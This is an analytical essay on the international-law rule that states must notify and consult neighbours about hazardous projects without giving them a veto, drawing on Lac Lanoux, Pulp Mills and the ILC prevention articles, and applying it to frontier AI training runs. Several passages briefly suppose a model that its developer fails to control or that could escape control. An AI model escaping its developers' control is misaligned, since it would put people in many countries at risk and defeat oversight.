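# Consultation without a veto in international law and its application to AI training

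## Notification, consultation, negotiation and consent

Consultation without a veto is a rule of international law about projects in one country that may harm people in another. A country that builds a dam or a chemical works near its border, or lets a company build one, gains jobs or electricity, but part of the risk falls on people across the border, who have no vote on the project. Their own government will want a say, and international law has to settle how much it gets.

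A state whose project may harm a neighbour must usually consult that neighbour in good faith but does not need its agreement. This was the outcome in the Lac Lanoux arbitration (France and Spain, 1957) and in the International Court of Justice's judgment in Pulp Mills (Argentina v. Uruguay, 2010). The same problem arises when a company trains one of the most capable AI models, because the work happens in one country and a dangerous model could do damage in many. Whether the existing duties apply to AI at all is a separate and harder question. Here, the *host state* is the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction, the project takes place, and an *affected state* is one that the project may harm.

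### The ladder

If a government plans to license a chemical works on a river a few kilometres above the border, the least it can owe the country downstream is *notification*, which means telling the other government about the plan and providing enough information to judge the effects. Article 8 of the *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, sets out this duty in detail. It requires the host to share both its risk analysis and the raw figures, but only the information it has. The downstream government can then check the figures, reply, and prepare its waterworks for a spill, but notification alone does not oblige the host to discuss the plant.

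A right to *consultation* lets the downstream government ask for changes, such as storage tanks farther from the bank or an alarm line to its own waterworks, and the host must consider these requests before it decides. If the downstream government offers to share the cost, the Commission thinks it may be reasonable to expect the host to adopt more expensive and more effective safeguards. But if the talks fail, Article 9 still allows the host to authorise the plant, as long as it takes its neighbour's interests into account.

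In a *negotiation* the two governments look for an agreement. When West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands could not settle how to divide the seabed of the North Sea, the International Court of Justice told them in 1969 to negotiate, and added that talks are not meaningful if one side insists on its own position without contemplating any change to it. Each state could therefore demand real movement from the others, but not that the talks succeed. Negotiation and consultation are closer than the image of a ladder suggests, because the International Law Commission applies the same standard of good faith to both and expects consulting states to aim at solutions that both can accept. Pemmaraju (2023), who steered the Commission's drafting as its last special rapporteur on the subject, treats notifying, consulting and negotiating in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous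 Activities* as parts of one duty, which does not require the neighbour's consent.

*Prior consent* gives an affected state a veto, whereas notification, consultation and negotiation only let it learn of a plan, argue against it and perhaps delay it. Under the Basel Convention of 1989, a treaty on hazardous waste, an exporter may not ship its waste until the importing state has agreed in writing. That state can refuse the shipment or attach conditions to its consent, but it cannot dictate what the exporter does with the waste instead. The waste in this example would end up on the consenting state's own soil, whereas a consent requirement for the chemical works would reach much further, because it would let the downstream government stop a plant in another country.

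### The no-harm rule and due diligence

States acquire legal duties towards one another mainly by treaty and by custom. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it. Custom arises from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. It binds even states that never signed anything, with a narrow exception for those that persistently objected while the rule was forming. France and Spain had treaties about the waters they shared, as did Argentina and Uruguay, but a state worried about a foreign training run has no comparable treaty and would have to argue from custom.

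The Commission's articles are not in themselves a treaty or custom. The Commission wrote them as a framework convention, but Pemmaraju recounts that the UN General Assembly only took note of them. Each article's authority depends on how far it records existing custom, and the Commission's job includes proposing new law as well as recording existing law. The Rio Declaration of 1992, a statement of principles from a UN conference on environment and development, has the same limited standing.

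No one seriously disputes that the *no-harm rule* is customary international law. It obliges a state to use the means at its disposal to prevent activities on its territory from causing significant harm to other states. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Global Commons* (Brunnée and Schrijver, 2023) calls it the central rule of international environmental law. The rule goes back to a dispute over a Canadian company's smelter at Trail, British Columbia. According to the case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, sulphur dioxide from the smelter damaged trees, soil and crops across the border in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitral tribunal set up by Canada and the United States held that no state may use its territory, or permit others to use it, so as to cause injury by fumes in another state, provided the injury is serious and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal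 also held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct even though a company ran it.

The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 9 April 1949* (1949) in the Corfu Channel case applied the idea outside pollution. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946. The Court never established who laid the mines, but found that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, because Albanian lookouts watched the strait closely. It held that Albania should therefore have warned the ships. No treaty imposed that duty, and the Court derived it from general principles, including every state's obligation not to knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states.

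Principle 2 of the Rio Declaration gives the modern form of the rule. States have a sovereign right to exploit their own resources and a responsibility to ensure that activities under their jurisdiction or control do not damage the environment elsewhere. The Court confirmed in a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons that this general obligation is part of international law, and Brunnée and Schrijver list three later judgments that repeat the point. The International Law Commission sets the threshold at "significant" harm, which must be more than detectable but need not be serious. It considers probability and magnitude together, so a small chance of disaster can qualify, as can a large chance of ordinary damage.

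The no-harm rule holds states to a standard of *due diligence*, so a state that makes reasonable efforts to prevent harm to its neighbours does not break the rule if harm still occurs. In the Alabama arbitration of 1872, over warships that British yards had supplied to the Confederacy during the American Civil War, Britain and the United States disagreed about how much care the standard required. Britain proposed "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States wanted care in proportion to the magnitude of the matter. The arbitrators leaned towards the American view and faulted Britain for overlooking that a state must amend its laws when these are insufficient. The Commission likewise ties the degree of care to the degree of hazard. It asks for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement for ultrahazardous activities, and it expects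 governments to keep up with technical change. It makes some allowance for poorer states, but even they must keep watch over hazardous activities.

Under this standard, a host state could not excuse itself by pointing out that it has no statutes on training runs. But an accident would not by itself prove a breach, and a court would have trouble saying what a careful government would do about a training run, because the Commission measures national rules against accepted international standards, and those for AI are still new.

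### Why procedure came to matter

A standard of effort is of little use to an affected state that cannot see what effort was made. The International Court of Justice recognised this difficulty in 1949. Because a state has exclusive control within its frontiers, its victim often cannot produce direct proof, so the Court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence. Notification addresses the same difficulty before the damage occurs. The host state also needs information from its neighbour to plan well. The International Law Commission observes that the neighbour may know better than anyone which ecosystem or stretch of its border is most vulnerable.

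The Commission prefers prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident destroyed. Under a due-diligence standard, the affected state may not receive compensation at all, since a host that took proper care has done no wrong. The affected state therefore has the most to gain from speaking while the plan can still change. The drafters could not simply ban the dangerous projects, because these are lawful and often valuable to the host. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first special rapporteur, saw no simple formula that would reconcile one state's freedom of action with another's freedom from harm. But he found a constant duty in state practice to contain the danger, if possible on terms agreed with those exposed to it.

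Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration calls for states to give prior and timely notice, with the relevant information, and to consult at an early stage and in good faith. The legal force of these steps took longer to settle. According to Pemmaraju, Quentin-Baxter had proposed a sentence saying that skipping a step should not in itself give the neighbour a right of action, but his successor, Julio Barboza, proposed deleting it after criticism inside and outside the Commission. In Pulp Mills, in 2010, the Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties without finding that the mill had done any unlawful harm.

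### What happens in a training run

An AI model of the kind at issue is a very large file of numbers called parameters. A *training run* is the computation that sets them. It takes weeks or months and uses many thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres.

Researchers first train small models to estimate how a larger one will perform, then propose the larger model's size, training data and computing budget. The company's executives approve the budget and commit the chips. In *pre-training*, the model starts with random parameters and repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely. Engineers monitor the process, save copies at intervals, and can stop or restart it.

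*Reinforcement learning* usually follows. The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a mathematical problem, and a person, software or another model scores the attempts. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Research leads choose the tasks and decide how long to continue. Much of a model's practical skill comes from this stage.

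Throughout this process, staff, and sometimes outside evaluators or government institutes, test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Executives then decide on release. They may give a few customers access, open the model to the public on servers the company controls, or publish the parameters, after which nobody can withdraw them. A model can be dangerous before release, because companies use unreleased models internally and a thief could copy the parameters as soon as they exist.

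Private companies ordinarily make these decisions, whereas the duties to notify, consult, negotiate and obtain consent fall on states. International law usually addresses this by requiring states to regulate companies. According to the International Law Commission, the host state need not run a plant itself, but it must set up and apply a regulatory framework and notify its neighbours of private plans as well as its own. When a fire at the Swiss chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged a lack of due diligence in regulating its industry. Article 6 also requires the host state to make hazardous activities subject to its prior authorisation, which gives it a natural opportunity to consult its neighbours before approving them. Training runs generally need no such authorisation, so a company may start one without the government knowing. A government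 that wanted to consult others about a run would first need the power to find out about it and hold it back.

The host state would also have to choose when to notify other states. Engineers across the border can calculate the flooding from a dam's blueprint. The plan for a training run reveals much less, because developers can forecast a model's general performance but learn many of its particular abilities only by testing it. Foreign governments notified at the planning stage could still influence the run but would have little information with which to judge it. After testing they would know more, but by then the company would have spent the money and the parameters would exist. The Commission's articles ease this problem somewhat. They require the host to pass on data that becomes available after the first notice, and to require fresh authorisation for any major change, such as the large-scale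 use of new technology in an existing activity. By analogy, a long new phase of reinforcement learning on a finished model might count as a major change.

Foreign governments have clear reasons to want a say in AI training. A model that is good at breaking into computers, or one that its developer fails to control, could do damage almost anywhere, and most governments have no authority over the companies that train such models. Some will also fear for their own firms and armed forces if a rival gets ahead. That worry is understandable, but it does not fit well under a rule about injury to people, property and the environment.

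## Why affected states have no veto

In the 1950s Spain objected to a hydroelectric scheme in the French Pyrenees because its farmers might lose water and France would gain the physical power to cut them off. Spain argued that France could not build without Spanish agreement, in effect claiming a right of prior consent. A five-member arbitral tribunal rejected the claim in *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), and its award explains why an affected state has no veto.

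### The lake and the diversion

Lake Lanoux lies wholly in France. Its water naturally runs into the river Carol, which flows for about 25 kilometres through France, crosses into Spain at Puigcerdà and eventually reaches the Mediterranean. Electricité de France wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and send the water down the other side of the watershed into the Ariège, which drains to the Atlantic. *The Rôle of Adjudication in International River Disputes* (Laylin and Bianchi, 1959), citing France's pleadings, reports that the water would fall 780 metres to a power station and generate enough electricity for a city of 326,000 people. The water to be diverted made up a quarter of the flow of the Carol, which 18,000 farmers in Spain used.

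France would replace the water it took by bringing an equal volume from the Ariège through a five-kilometre tunnel and releasing it into the Carol above the canal that served the Spanish users. Engineers would measure the lake's natural inflow at least weekly and return the same amount. If the tunnel failed, they could open valves at the lake and let the water run down its old course. France had at first offered much less, and promised full return only in 1954.

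The two countries had settled their border in the 1866 Treaty of Bayonne, and an Additional Act of the same date governed the waters they shared. Article 8 of the Act puts waters under the sovereignty of the state where they lie, subject to any changes the two governments have agreed. Articles 9 and 10 protect existing uses and divide the surplus at low water. Under Article 11, a state must notify its neighbour of planned works that might change the course or volume of a river the neighbour uses, so that the neighbour can lodge claims in time and both sides' interests are safeguarded. The Act does not expressly require the neighbour's agreement to such works. Spain argued that the Act requires it implicitly and that general international law requires it too.

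The tribunal first found that the scheme would not infringe Spain's rights under the Act, because as much water would cross the border as before. Spain objected that the Carol would now flow by French decision instead of by nature. The arbitrators answered that one volume of water can replace another if it serves human needs equally well. The tribunal then had to decide whether France needed Spain's agreement even for a scheme that took nothing from Spain.

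### Sovereignty as a presumption

France wanted the arbitrators to read every limit on its sovereignty narrowly, but they refused. The tribunal wrote that territorial sovereignty "plays the part of a presumption", which gives way to any international obligation, whatever its origin, but to nothing else. France was therefore free to build unless Spain could point to an obligation, in a treaty or in custom, that required Spain's consent.

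Spain challenged this starting point by describing the river as a community in which neither country could change the flow alone. If that were right, France would have had to explain why it needed no permission. The arbitrators thought the Additional Act ruled out such a community, because its detailed rules divide the waters between the two countries precisely to avoid the difficulties of joint ownership. A state worried about a foreign training run would have an even weaker argument than Spain's. It has no share in the data centre, the chips or the parameters, so it could not easily claim that the host state was disposing of common property.

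However, the presumption suited the facts of the 1957 case unusually well. The tribunal noted that the works stood entirely in France and that most of their effects, if not all, would occur there too. A host state could not say the same of a model with customers in a hundred countries, or one whose parameters had been stolen. Only an obligation can displace the presumption, but foreign effects give an affected state more grounds for arguing that one applies.

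### Must a right to refuse be arbitrary?

To assess Spain's demand, the tribunal considered what would happen if the talks failed. If France needed Spain's agreement and Spain withheld it, Spain's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition" would deprive France of the right to act on its own territory. The arbitrators observed that states generally avoid this result by obliging each other to seek an agreement without making the project depend on reaching one.

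The word "arbitrary" is the weak point, because a treaty could require the affected state's consent and also forbid it to refuse without good reason, leaving arbitrators to judge the reason. A downstream government would probably win such a case if it rejected a chemical works because the plans had no spill tanks, but would probably lose if it only wanted to protect its own chemical industry. Arbitrators can make such judgments. In the same paragraph, the tribunal accepted that a state may face sanctions for breaking off talks without justification, for abnormal delay, or for systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals. Deciding whether a refusal of consent is justified is not obviously harder than deciding whether a state has done any of these things.

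The arbitrators briefly considered a role for outside judges. They said that the Spanish argument, taken to its extreme, would mean either that every dispute suspends a state's powers or that every dispute must go to a third party, and that international practice supported neither. France and Spain had signed an arbitration treaty in 1929, so reviewable consent could have worked between them. If the rule had applied to all states, often no court could have reviewed a refusal, because an international court could normally hear a case only if both states had accepted its jurisdiction, as is still true today.

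Some lawyers at the time wanted to fill this gap. Laylin and Bianchi cite a 1958 resolution by a committee of the American Bar Association, under which states sharing a river should not act alone when they disagree and should treat adjudication as a proper way to settle the dispute. A state planning a project would then wait for a judge's decision, not its neighbour's consent. Laylin and Bianchi also favoured adjudication, but they were not neutral, because their law firm was advising Iran and Pakistan, both downstream states in river disputes. They quote William Rogers, then US Attorney General, who thought that the mere availability of a court often leads parties to settle.

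Review by arbitrators would answer only part of the host state's objection. The project would have to wait for their ruling, and a rival could benefit from the delay even if it expected to lose. To review a training run, the arbitrators would also need test results and security details that neither the company nor its government wants to hand over.

The tribunal treated the two governments' possible misconduct differently. It answered Spain's fear that France might one day cut off the water by saying that the law does not presume bad faith, yet it assumed that Spain might use a veto arbitrarily. This difference can reasonably be defended, because France would break its promises by cutting off the water, whereas a state with an unrestricted veto breaks no rule when it refuses for a bad reason. But that defence applies only to an unrestricted veto, so the paralysis argument is strong against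 the right that Spain claimed and much weaker against a consent requirement that a court could police.

### The search for a consent rule

The tribunal called prior consent an "essential restriction" on sovereignty and would accept it only on clear and convincing evidence. It acknowledged that such arrangements exist, for example where two states govern a territory jointly, but considered them exceptional. This standard of proof is slightly at odds with the tribunal's earlier refusal to read limits on sovereignty narrowly. Perhaps the best explanation is that a consent requirement lets another state block a decision, while a duty to notify or consult affects only how the decision is reached. The standard made little difference, because the tribunal found nothing in the treaty or in custom that favoured Spain's reading.

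Spain's main textual argument was that the duty to give notice in Article 11 implies that the neighbour must agree, because notice exists to protect the neighbour's interests. The tribunal replied that notice is useful without a veto, because it lets the neighbour claim compensation and defend its interests in time. It added that drafters who wanted to require consent would not have mentioned notice, because a consent requirement already implies it. This second point is weak, since the Basel Convention on hazardous waste explicitly requires both. But the first point is enough to defeat Spain's inference, and it applies equally to AI. A host state that agreed to notify others of its training runs would not thereby have agreed to let them block those runs.

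Spain also relied on Articles 15 and 16, under which local water disputes go to higher officials and finally to the two governments. The tribunal found that these articles impose only a duty to consult.

The diplomatic record was less favorable to France. In February 1920, its foreign ministry told the Spanish ambassador that France entirely agreed that the diversion could be definitively settled only with Spain's agreement. The tribunal drew no direct conclusion from this, because the schemes of that period largely involved diverting water without returning it. It also warned against relying on isolated expressions from long negotiations, in which governments soften their positions to get something in return. That seems sensible, because host states would have reason to avoid conciliatory letters if such a letter could create a veto.

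To establish a rule of general international law, Spain cited many river treaties, decisions of the German, Swiss and American federal courts, and more than thirty legal writers. The tribunal held that these did not establish a custom, let alone a general principle of law, that states may use the water power of international rivers only by prior agreement. On this point it closely examined only the League of Nations' *Convention relating to the Development of Hydraulic Power* (1923), negotiated in Geneva. According to the tribunal, the first draft required the states to agree, but the negotiators rejected that requirement. Article 1 of the final text preserves each state's right, within the limits of international law, to develop water power on its own territory as it thinks desirable. The preamble names France but not Spain among the participating states, so the convention mattered as evidence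 of what governments believed the law to be. Governments that had considered and rejected a consent requirement could hardly have believed that the law already imposed one.

The convention, however, can oblige states to do more than join in a common study, the only duty the tribunal found in it. Under Article 4, a state whose works might cause "serious prejudice" to another party must also negotiate with it, with a view to agreements "which will allow such operations to be executed". A lawyer for Spain could have argued that seriously harmful works may therefore proceed only under an agreement. The argument would probably have failed, because Article 1 supports the opposite reading and Article 4 does not specify what happens if the talks fail. But it is stronger than the award suggests, at least for a project that threatens serious harm.

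Article 12 of the League of Nations convention, which also bears on reviewable consent, lets the parties submit disputes to an advisory body but exempts any state that declares that developing water power would seriously damage its economy or security. If governments wanted this exemption for dams, they would probably want one for AI models with military uses.

The arbitrators wrote that practice did not "so far" support a consent rule, which left room for custom to change. In the law of rivers, custom has developed towards fuller consultation. *Rivers* (Criddle and Fox-Decent, 2026) describes a requirement that upstream and downstream states consult and negotiate in good faith to find mutually satisfactory solutions. To establish a consent rule for AI training, an affected state would have to show that governments ask for foreign consent to training runs because they believe the law obliges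 them to, and there is no sign that any government does.

### If Spain had stood to lose water

The outcome depended heavily on the finding that Spain would lose no water. France had pleaded only that it needed no consent if its neighbour suffered no serious prejudice. Laylin and Bianchi report that France added in its second written pleading that an upstream state must respect its neighbour's interests by paying compensation, building in safeguards, or even giving up the project if it cannot avoid serious injury. Spain accepted that a state may use its own stretch of a river alone if it causes the neighbour only slight damage and inconvenience. The dispute was therefore over a large physical change that would leave Spain with as much water as before.

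Read narrowly, the Lac Lanoux award therefore establishes only that a host state needs no consent for a project that does its neighbour no serious harm. But the paralysis argument does not depend on how much harm a project does, and the tribunal stated its conclusion about custom in general terms. The International Law Commission later took the broader view, since its Article 9 requires no consent even for projects that carry a risk of significant harm. The broader view is now the better statement of the law, but the tribunal did not need it to decide the case, and a host state that cited Lac Lanoux alone for it would overstate what the award decided.

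Even on the broader view, a state that does not need consent may not cause serious harm. In paragraph 13 the tribunal considered a principle that would forbid an upstream state to alter a river in a way that seriously prejudices the state below. It did not decide whether the principle existed, because France would not be altering the water that reached Spain. According to the case summary in *Other Tribunals*, a collection of river cases, France could not have pursued its interests by injuring its neighbours, which is a firmer position than the award's. A protocol to the 1923 convention also leaves states responsible for any injury their works cause. The arbitrators added that a state which acts while a dispute is unresolved risks a tribunal later finding that it exceeded its rights.

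The no-harm rule and a veto can both restrain a dangerous project, but a veto lets the affected state stop it beforehand without having to prove anything. Under the no-harm rule, the host state decides first, and its neighbour may have to persuade a court that the decision was wrong.

This order was tolerable at Lake Lanoux because both sides could check the central promise. France undertook to return a stated quantity of water and offered Spain access to the installations. Both states could detect a shortfall, and engineers could correct it by opening a valve. A state that hosts a training run cannot offer to restore what a model takes from other countries, and before testing it may not know whether the model could do serious harm. It would have to rely on the general argument against vetoes, without the finding that made France's case easy. The affected state might win its case only after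 damage that no court could undo.

### Abnormal risk

In paragraph 6 the tribunal listed arguments that Spain could have made but mostly had not. Spain did not claim that the returned water would be polluted or at the wrong temperature. In its pleadings it mentioned the complexity of the controls, possible negligence at the gates and the danger of a blocked tunnel, but it did not press the argument that the machinery would fail. The arbitrators observed that nobody had alleged any risk beyond those of similar works "found all over the world", or clearly affirmed an "abnormal risk" to neighbourly relations or to the use of the water.

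The tribunal's remark about abnormal risk concerns what Spain had failed to plead. It appears in the part of the award on whether the scheme infringed Spain's rights, several paragraphs before the discussion of prior agreement, and it does not establish that an abnormal risk would have given Spain a veto. If Spain had proved such a risk, the tribunal would most naturally have found that this particular scheme breached the Additional Act, or that France had to make it safer. The tribunal did not consider whether some risks are so extreme that the threatened state's consent should be necessary. The award therefore leaves such a rule open for abnormal risks but is not authority for it.

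An affected state should make specific objections. Suppose a host state is about to authorise a training run that will probably produce a strong dual-use model, one that helps programmers repair software and could help attackers break into it. A foreign government that complained about the dangers of AI in general would repeat Spain's mistake. It would do better to identify the ability it fears and the systems at risk in its own country, and to explain how the model could escape control and why the planned safeguards would not be enough.

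The host state would reply that companies train models all the time. Whether this answer succeeds depends on which models the training run is compared with. The arbitrators compared the French scheme with "other works of the same kind", and by 1957 engineers had long experience of dams and tunnels. Almost any run looks normal when compared with AI models generally. But there may be only a handful of models with a similar ability to attack computer networks, all of them recent, and a run meant to surpass them has no real precedent. This narrower comparison seems fairer to the tribunal's reasoning, since familiar works are reassuring only because people know how they fail. But the company would hold most of the evidence, so the affected state might struggle to make the allegation clearly enough.

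### Means of action

Spain also had a political fear, that the works would let France stop the water if it chose to. It argued that this power would destroy the equality between the two countries under the Treaty of Bayonne. The tribunal answered in paragraph 9 that cutting off the flow would dry out France's own farmland along the Carol and expose France to reprisals along the whole border. France had also formally promised not to interfere with the returned water, and the law does not presume bad faith. The tribunal added that the treaty made the two states equal in law but not in power. If it had required equal power, it would also have had to ban military works on both sides of the frontier.

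The tribunal added, more generally, that technical progress had given people tools they could use to serve the common good or to break their promises. The risk of misuse had not so far led to a rule requiring a state to get authorisation from those it might threaten before possessing such "means of action". The tribunal knew of no rule, in the treaty or in general international law, that stops a state pursuing its legitimate interests from gaining the ability to injure a neighbour seriously, if causing that injury would break its obligations.

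This is the most useful passage in the award for a state that hosts AI training. If a foreign government objected that a new model would let the host attack its power grid, the host could answer that having the capability is not an attack, and that no general rule requires it to ask permission to acquire that capability. Later treaties have not changed that. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for instance, forbids its parties to possess biological weapons, but they accepted the ban by joining, and it gives threatened states no power of authorisation.

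Some of the tribunal's reassurances don't apply well to AI, though. Cutting off the Carol would have hurt French farmers, but a cyberattack need not hurt the country that launches it. The attacker can also often hide, which makes reprisals less certain. France had also given a formal assurance, which the arbitrators treated as part of the project. A host state that refused to promise anything about how it would use a model could not rely on that part of the reasoning.

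Paragraph 9 deals with a government that deliberately breaks its word. The presumption of good faith applies to the host state, so it does not address the risk that a criminal steals the parameters, a customer misuses the model, or the developer loses control of it. These dangers are more like the failed valve and the blocked tunnel than a French decision to cut off the water, so an affected state should raise them as abnormal risks under paragraph 6. The award offers very little help to a state that fears the host government itself.

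## How long the host state must wait

Even without a veto, an affected state can delay a project for as long as the host has to consult it. The leading judgment on the length of that delay is the International Court of Justice's *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Uruguay had licensed two pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina. The treaty governing the river sets out a consultation procedure with time limits that add up to 390 days. The Court held that Uruguay could not authorise any work on the mills until the procedure was over, but could then build without Argentina's agreement.

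### The timetable on the River Uruguay

The treaty, the 1975 Statute of the River Uruguay, created a joint commission called CARU, its Spanish acronym. A country planning works that could affect navigation, the river's flow or its water quality must inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide provisionally whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other country. If CARU finds that it might, or cannot decide, the planning country must notify its neighbour through CARU, with enough technical data for the neighbour to judge the effects. Both countries must agree to any CARU decision, so Argentina could trigger this notification by refusing to accept that a plan was harmless.

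The neighbour then has 180 days to respond, starting when its delegation receives the complete file. CARU may extend this period for a complex plan. If the neighbour raises no objection in time, work may start. An objection must identify the harmful part of the plan, give technical reasons and suggest changes. The two governments then have another 180 days to try to agree. If they fail, either can take the dispute to the Court. The full 390 days apply only when the neighbour objects at the last moment and the talks fail. The wait is shorter if the neighbour objects early and longer if the file is incomplete.

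### What Uruguay did

On 22 July 2002, the Spanish company ENCE applied to build a mill near Fray Bentos and submitted an environmental impact assessment. CARU's president asked Uruguay for a copy in October 2002 and again in April 2003, but received only a summary written for the public. CARU asked twice more for details. On 8 October 2003, the Uruguayan delegation told CARU that a report would follow very shortly, and the next day Uruguay granted the initial environmental authorisation. It sent Argentina the impact assessment on 27 October and the ministry's complete file on 7 November.

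The Finnish company Botnia applied for a second mill, a few kilometres downstream, on 31 March 2004. CARU asked Uruguay for more information that November. Uruguay authorised the mill on 14 February 2005 without sending CARU any documents about it. Between April and August, Uruguay also approved site clearance, a port, a chimney and concrete foundations. Argentina received the file in stages between August 2005 and January 2006.

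By then the two presidents had agreed to talk. A group of experts from both countries met twelve times between 3 August 2005 and 30 January 2006, while construction of the Botnia mill continued. Uruguay declared the talks a failure on 31 January and Argentina did so on 3 February.

Obeying the Statute would have delayed Uruguay only a little. If it had informed CARU on the day ENCE applied, and every stage had taken its full length, the 390 days would have ended in mid-August 2003, almost eight weeks before Uruguay authorised the mill. For Botnia they would have ended on 25 April 2005, ten weeks after the authorisation. Both dates could have been later, because the 180 days start only once the file is complete, and Uruguay's own officials had to ask the companies for more information. Still, a consultation delays a project much less when it runs alongside a review that the host would carry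 out anyway.

### Notice before the decision

The International Court of Justice held that a host must inform CARU once its plan is developed enough for a preliminary view, and at the latest after it receives the application for initial authorisation but before it grants it. The Court rejected Uruguay's argument that CARU could not judge a plan until all the technical data existed, which might be after the initial authorisation. This early notice need not contain a full impact assessment, because CARU only has to decide whether the plan belongs in the procedure. The later notification to the neighbour must contain the full assessment and arrive before the host decides whether the project is environmentally viable. The Court wanted the neighbour to help make the assessment complete, which it can hardly do once officials have relied on the assessment to approve the plan.

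Two notices would suit AI training fairly well. A host state could report the size and purpose of a planned run immediately, then send forecasts, safeguards and test results from earlier models once it had collected them. But the full assessment would still have to come before the decision, when nobody can yet test the model itself.

Uruguay also pointed out that ENCE's representatives had told CARU about their mill in July 2002, and Botnia's in April 2004. The Court held that information from companies or other private sources cannot replace notice from the state, because the treaty puts the duty on the state. It cited an earlier case in which Djibouti had learned from the press why France refused it legal assistance, and the Court had held that this did not count as France giving its reasons. AI developers often publish a system card, a report on a new model's abilities and safeguards,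 usually when they release the model. Under the same rule, a host state could not treat the card's publication as notice to its neighbours. It could forward a draft through official channels, but would have to do so while the decision was still open.

Uruguay's remaining defences were that it had followed its own environmental legislation and that Argentina had agreed to a different procedure. The Court rejected the first under the settled rule that a state cannot use its domestic law to justify breaking a treaty. On the second, it accepted that two states may replace the treaty procedure for a particular project. The foreign ministers had agreed in March 2004 that Uruguay would send CARU information on the construction of the ENCE mill, but Uruguay never sent it, so the agreement did not release Uruguay from its original duty. Argentina did not lose its complaints by joining the expert talks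 in 2005, because a waiver of such rights must be clear and unequivocal. An affected state can therefore accept late talks and still object to the delay. Governments that find 390 days too long for a training run can agree on a shorter period.

### No authorisation while the talks last

The 1975 Statute does not expressly say whether the host may build during the negotiations. Uruguay accepted that international law generally forbids it, but claimed an exception for preparatory work. The International Court of Justice rejected the exception, treating site clearing and foundation work as part of building the mill. The host may neither build nor authorise building while the procedure is under way, because negotiating about a project that is already going ahead would have no purpose.

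The strict treatment of preparatory work makes sense here because Argentina objected above all to the location, and construction at Fray Bentos made it increasingly expensive for Uruguay to consider another site. Authorising a project has a similar effect even before work begins, because officials would have to reverse their own decision to accommodate their neighbour.

The International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties, according to the Court's press release. Gilas notes that the one vote against came from Santiago Torres Bernárdez, the judge Uruguay had appointed for the case. The finding was therefore hardly controversial within the Court.

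### Building after the talks fail

The majority rejected Argentina's position that the standstill should last until the Court had ruled. It found no such duty in the Statute and noted that the Statute lets the Court settle disputes about the treaty but does not give it the role of licensing mills. Once the negotiation period ends, the host may therefore build "at its own risk". The Court held that this period ended on 3 February 2006, when both governments had declared that the talks had failed.

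Argentina had already asked the International Court of Justice to stop construction while the case was pending. *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2006), the Court's order of 13 July 2006, records Argentina's arguments that both mills would be working before any judgment, that their location would become irreversible, and that Uruguay could still easily stop because construction had only just begun. The Court declined to order a halt. It did not consider that building at the site created a *fait accompli*, and it warned that Uruguay bore all the risks of a later ruling against it. ENCE gave up its site in September 2006 for its own reasons, but the Botnia mill opened in November 2007 and had been running for more than two years when the Court gave its judgment in April 2010.

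Two judges rejected the majority's view that Uruguay could build once the talks had failed. *Declaration of Judge Skotnikov* (2010) argues that Uruguay had to either abandon the project or take the dispute to the Court itself. Article 12 provides that if the parties do not agree, the judicial procedure "shall be followed". Another article already lets either state sue, so on the majority's reading Article 12 adds nothing. Skotnikov also quoted the head of Uruguay's own delegation to CARU, who told a Senate committee in December 2005 that if Argentina had said no, the works would not have gone ahead and Uruguay would have had to go to an international tribunal. His disagreement carries particular weight because he was a permanent member of the Court and voted for every part of the decision.

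Vinuesa (2010), in *Dissenting opinion Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, reached the same conclusion, though his vote is less surprising because Argentina had appointed him for the case. The Court found that Uruguay had failed to negotiate properly, yet let it resume building as soon as the negotiations collapsed. Vinuesa thought this rewarded bad faith. He also suggested that even if a state may build on its own territory at its own risk, it should not start operating the plant, and so using the shared river, before the Court has ruled.

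Skotnikov probably has the better argument on the text of the Statute. The majority's result is much easier for a host state to accept, though, because the case took almost four years. If Argentina could have halted the project for that long, it would have had something close to a veto even with a weak case. The disagreement also matters less outside this treaty. Both judges relied on an article that sends the parties to a particular court, and states that have not agreed to go to court have no comparable ruling to wait for.

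Vinuesa's distinction between building and operating is attractive for AI because it would let a company train a model, but not release it, while a dispute was pending. But a trained model can be dangerous before its release, whereas a mill discharges nothing until it starts production. Building "at its own risk" is also fair only if the host bears most of the risk. Uruguay could lose its investment in the mill, but other countries could lose more than the host from a dangerous model.

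### Must a state agree to wait?

The Lac Lanoux tribunal had taken a more permissive view in 1957. In paragraph 16 of its award, it wrote that a state has to suspend its powers because of a dispute only if it has accepted an obligation to do so. States often promise to hold back during talks, and the tribunal thought this normal and useful. But it would not assume that such a promise lasts until the two sides agree, because a state that promised this would lose its freedom to negotiate.

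France had made a promise of this kind. In 1949 France and Spain set up a commission of engineers to study the lake, and agreed to leave things as they were until both governments decided otherwise. Read literally, this agreement would have let Spain block the scheme forever. The tribunal treated the promise as temporary, lasting only while the engineers did real work. The engineers achieved nothing at their first meeting in 1949 and did not meet again until August 1955, when they recorded that they could not succeed. France then made two further promises for limited periods. In November 1955 it gave a new commission three months to reach a conclusion. After that commission also failed, France told Spain on 21 March 1956 that it was resuming its freedom of action, and work restarted on 3 April.

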